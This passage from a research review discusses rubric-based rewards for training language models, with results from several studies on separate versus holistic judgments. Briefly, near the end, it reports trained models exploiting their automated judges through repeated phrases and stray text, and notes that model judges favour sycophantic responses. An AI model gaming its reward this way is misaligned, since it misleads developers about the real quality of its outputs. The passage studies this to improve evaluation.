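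A fixed rubric can also miss faults that appear only after training has begun. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) address this with OnlineRubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. During training, a language model compares responses from the current model with those from a reference model and proposes new criteria based on the differences. For example, if the current model has started to invent personal anecdotes, a new criterion could penalise them. The researchers report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks.

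*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach and also trains the rubric writer. The writer learns to produce criteria for each prompt that distinguish between responses, and these criteria change as the model being trained improves.

Comparing two responses is a good way to find criteria that a developer has overlooked, but the responses may differ in ways that don't affect quality. If only one has headings, a language model may propose "clear organisation" as a criterion. Organisation was one of the main themes among the criteria that OnlineRubrics produced, along with transparency, practicality and reasoning. Criteria about organisation may reflect a real benefit to readers, or they may explicitly reward surface style.

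Language models have biases too. In the counterfactual pairs described earlier, general-purpose models chose the sycophantic version much more often than people did. A rubric written by such a model might reward "validating the user's perspective", and a second model could apply that criterion consistently. Before using a new criterion, a developer should have people check that it belongs to the target dimension and should test it on pairs that differ only in style.

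### Do separate judgments work better than one choice?

The evidence from human labels is mixed. Wu and Aji found no significant improvement when crowdworkers judged several dimensions separately. Wu, Hu and colleagues used labels on parts of a response, and in their human evaluation, a model trained on those labels made fewer errors than one trained on overall preferences. However, the labels also marked where each error was, so the gain may have come from knowing the errors' locations and not from separating the criteria.

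NVIDIA later collected overall preferences for the responses in HelpSteer2 and compared them with the dataset's original ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Reward models trained on either kind of label performed about equally well, and the best model used both. A model trained on the helpfulness rating alone did about as well as one trained on all five attributes. These results measure general accuracy on a benchmark, so they don't show whether either kind of label was less biased towards length or formatting.

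Automated judges seem to benefit more, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from splitting the judgment. Guo and colleagues compared several ways of scoring computer science reviews with the rankings of seven specialists. The table shows how often each method agreed with the specialists on which system was better. Agreement by chance would be about 50%.

| Automated scoring method | Outline | Content | References |
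|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 43.9% | 35.6% | 56.9% |
| Instructions about the discipline, no rubric | 75.0% | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Broad aspects, equal weights | 77.3% | 52.6% | 64.2% |
| Detailed rubric, equal weights | 80.2% | 50.6% | 69.3% |
| Detailed rubric, learned weights | 81.0% | 50.6% | 70.2% |

The rubrics did much better than the holistic score, but most of the improvement for outlines came from telling the judge about the discipline, without splitting the score into separate judgments. The detailed rubric added about another five percentage points. For content, no method did much better than chance. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging long texts, and note that two automated judges also disagreed more about content than about outlines or references.

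Motwani and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with several kinds of reward. A frozen copy of the model judged its responses by scoring each one or comparing them in pairs, using either the whole rubric at once or criteria introduced one at a time. The table shows how often the trained model's stories beat the original model's according to GPT-5.2, and how much the trained model's HealthBench score improved.

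| Reward during training | Stories: win rate | Medical advice: gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added one at a time, scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added one at a time, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Switching from scores to comparisons helped much more than dividing the rubric for stories, but dividing the rubric helped more for medical advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than the quality of a plot. That explanation also fits their statistical argument, which requires a judge that can assess each criterion cleanly.

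But when criteria are added over time, the judge considers them separately and the model also faces a changing target, which is harder to exploit. An experiment that started with separate judgments of all 13 criteria would help isolate the effect of decomposition from that of the changing target.

Three professional annotators also compared stories from the fully trained model with stories from the original model, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the trained model's stories with those from a model trained on the whole rubric, so this result doesn't show which they would have preferred.

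Rewarding a judge for its separate judgments can make those judgments worse. Huo and colleagues trained an automated speech judge with rewards for its overall verdict, for its verdicts on the five dimensions, or for both. Rewarding only the dimension verdicts left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, at 69.5% before training and 71.2% after. But the judge's score on the dimensions fell from 52.4% to 45.7%, on a measure that weights A, B and tie equally.

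People called ties in more than half of their judgments on the dimensions, but the researchers left ties out of the reward for those dimensions, so the judge received no reward for recognising them. A developer who collects separate labels should therefore keep ties in training as well as in the questionnaire.

Few of these comparisons measure bias, but Motwani and colleagues did count repeated phrases, which a model may learn to produce if its judge doesn't penalize them. The repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on the whole rubric but fell to 7.5 with their full method. Some stories from the model trained on the whole rubric also contained stray non-English text. These are signs of a model exploiting its judge, and the full method appears to have reduced them, but they provide little evidence about whether human raters would be less influenced by length or a confident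 tone.

A developer could test that by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for instructions, which uses pairs that differ only in style and pairs that contain a known error. The developer would randomly assign raters to make an overall choice, to judge accuracy alone, or to judge accuracy along with several other criteria. If separate questions work as intended, the raters who judge accuracy should be less swayed by style and catch more errors than those who make an overall choice. Comparing the two groups that judge accuracy would show whether the extra criteria make those judgments worse.
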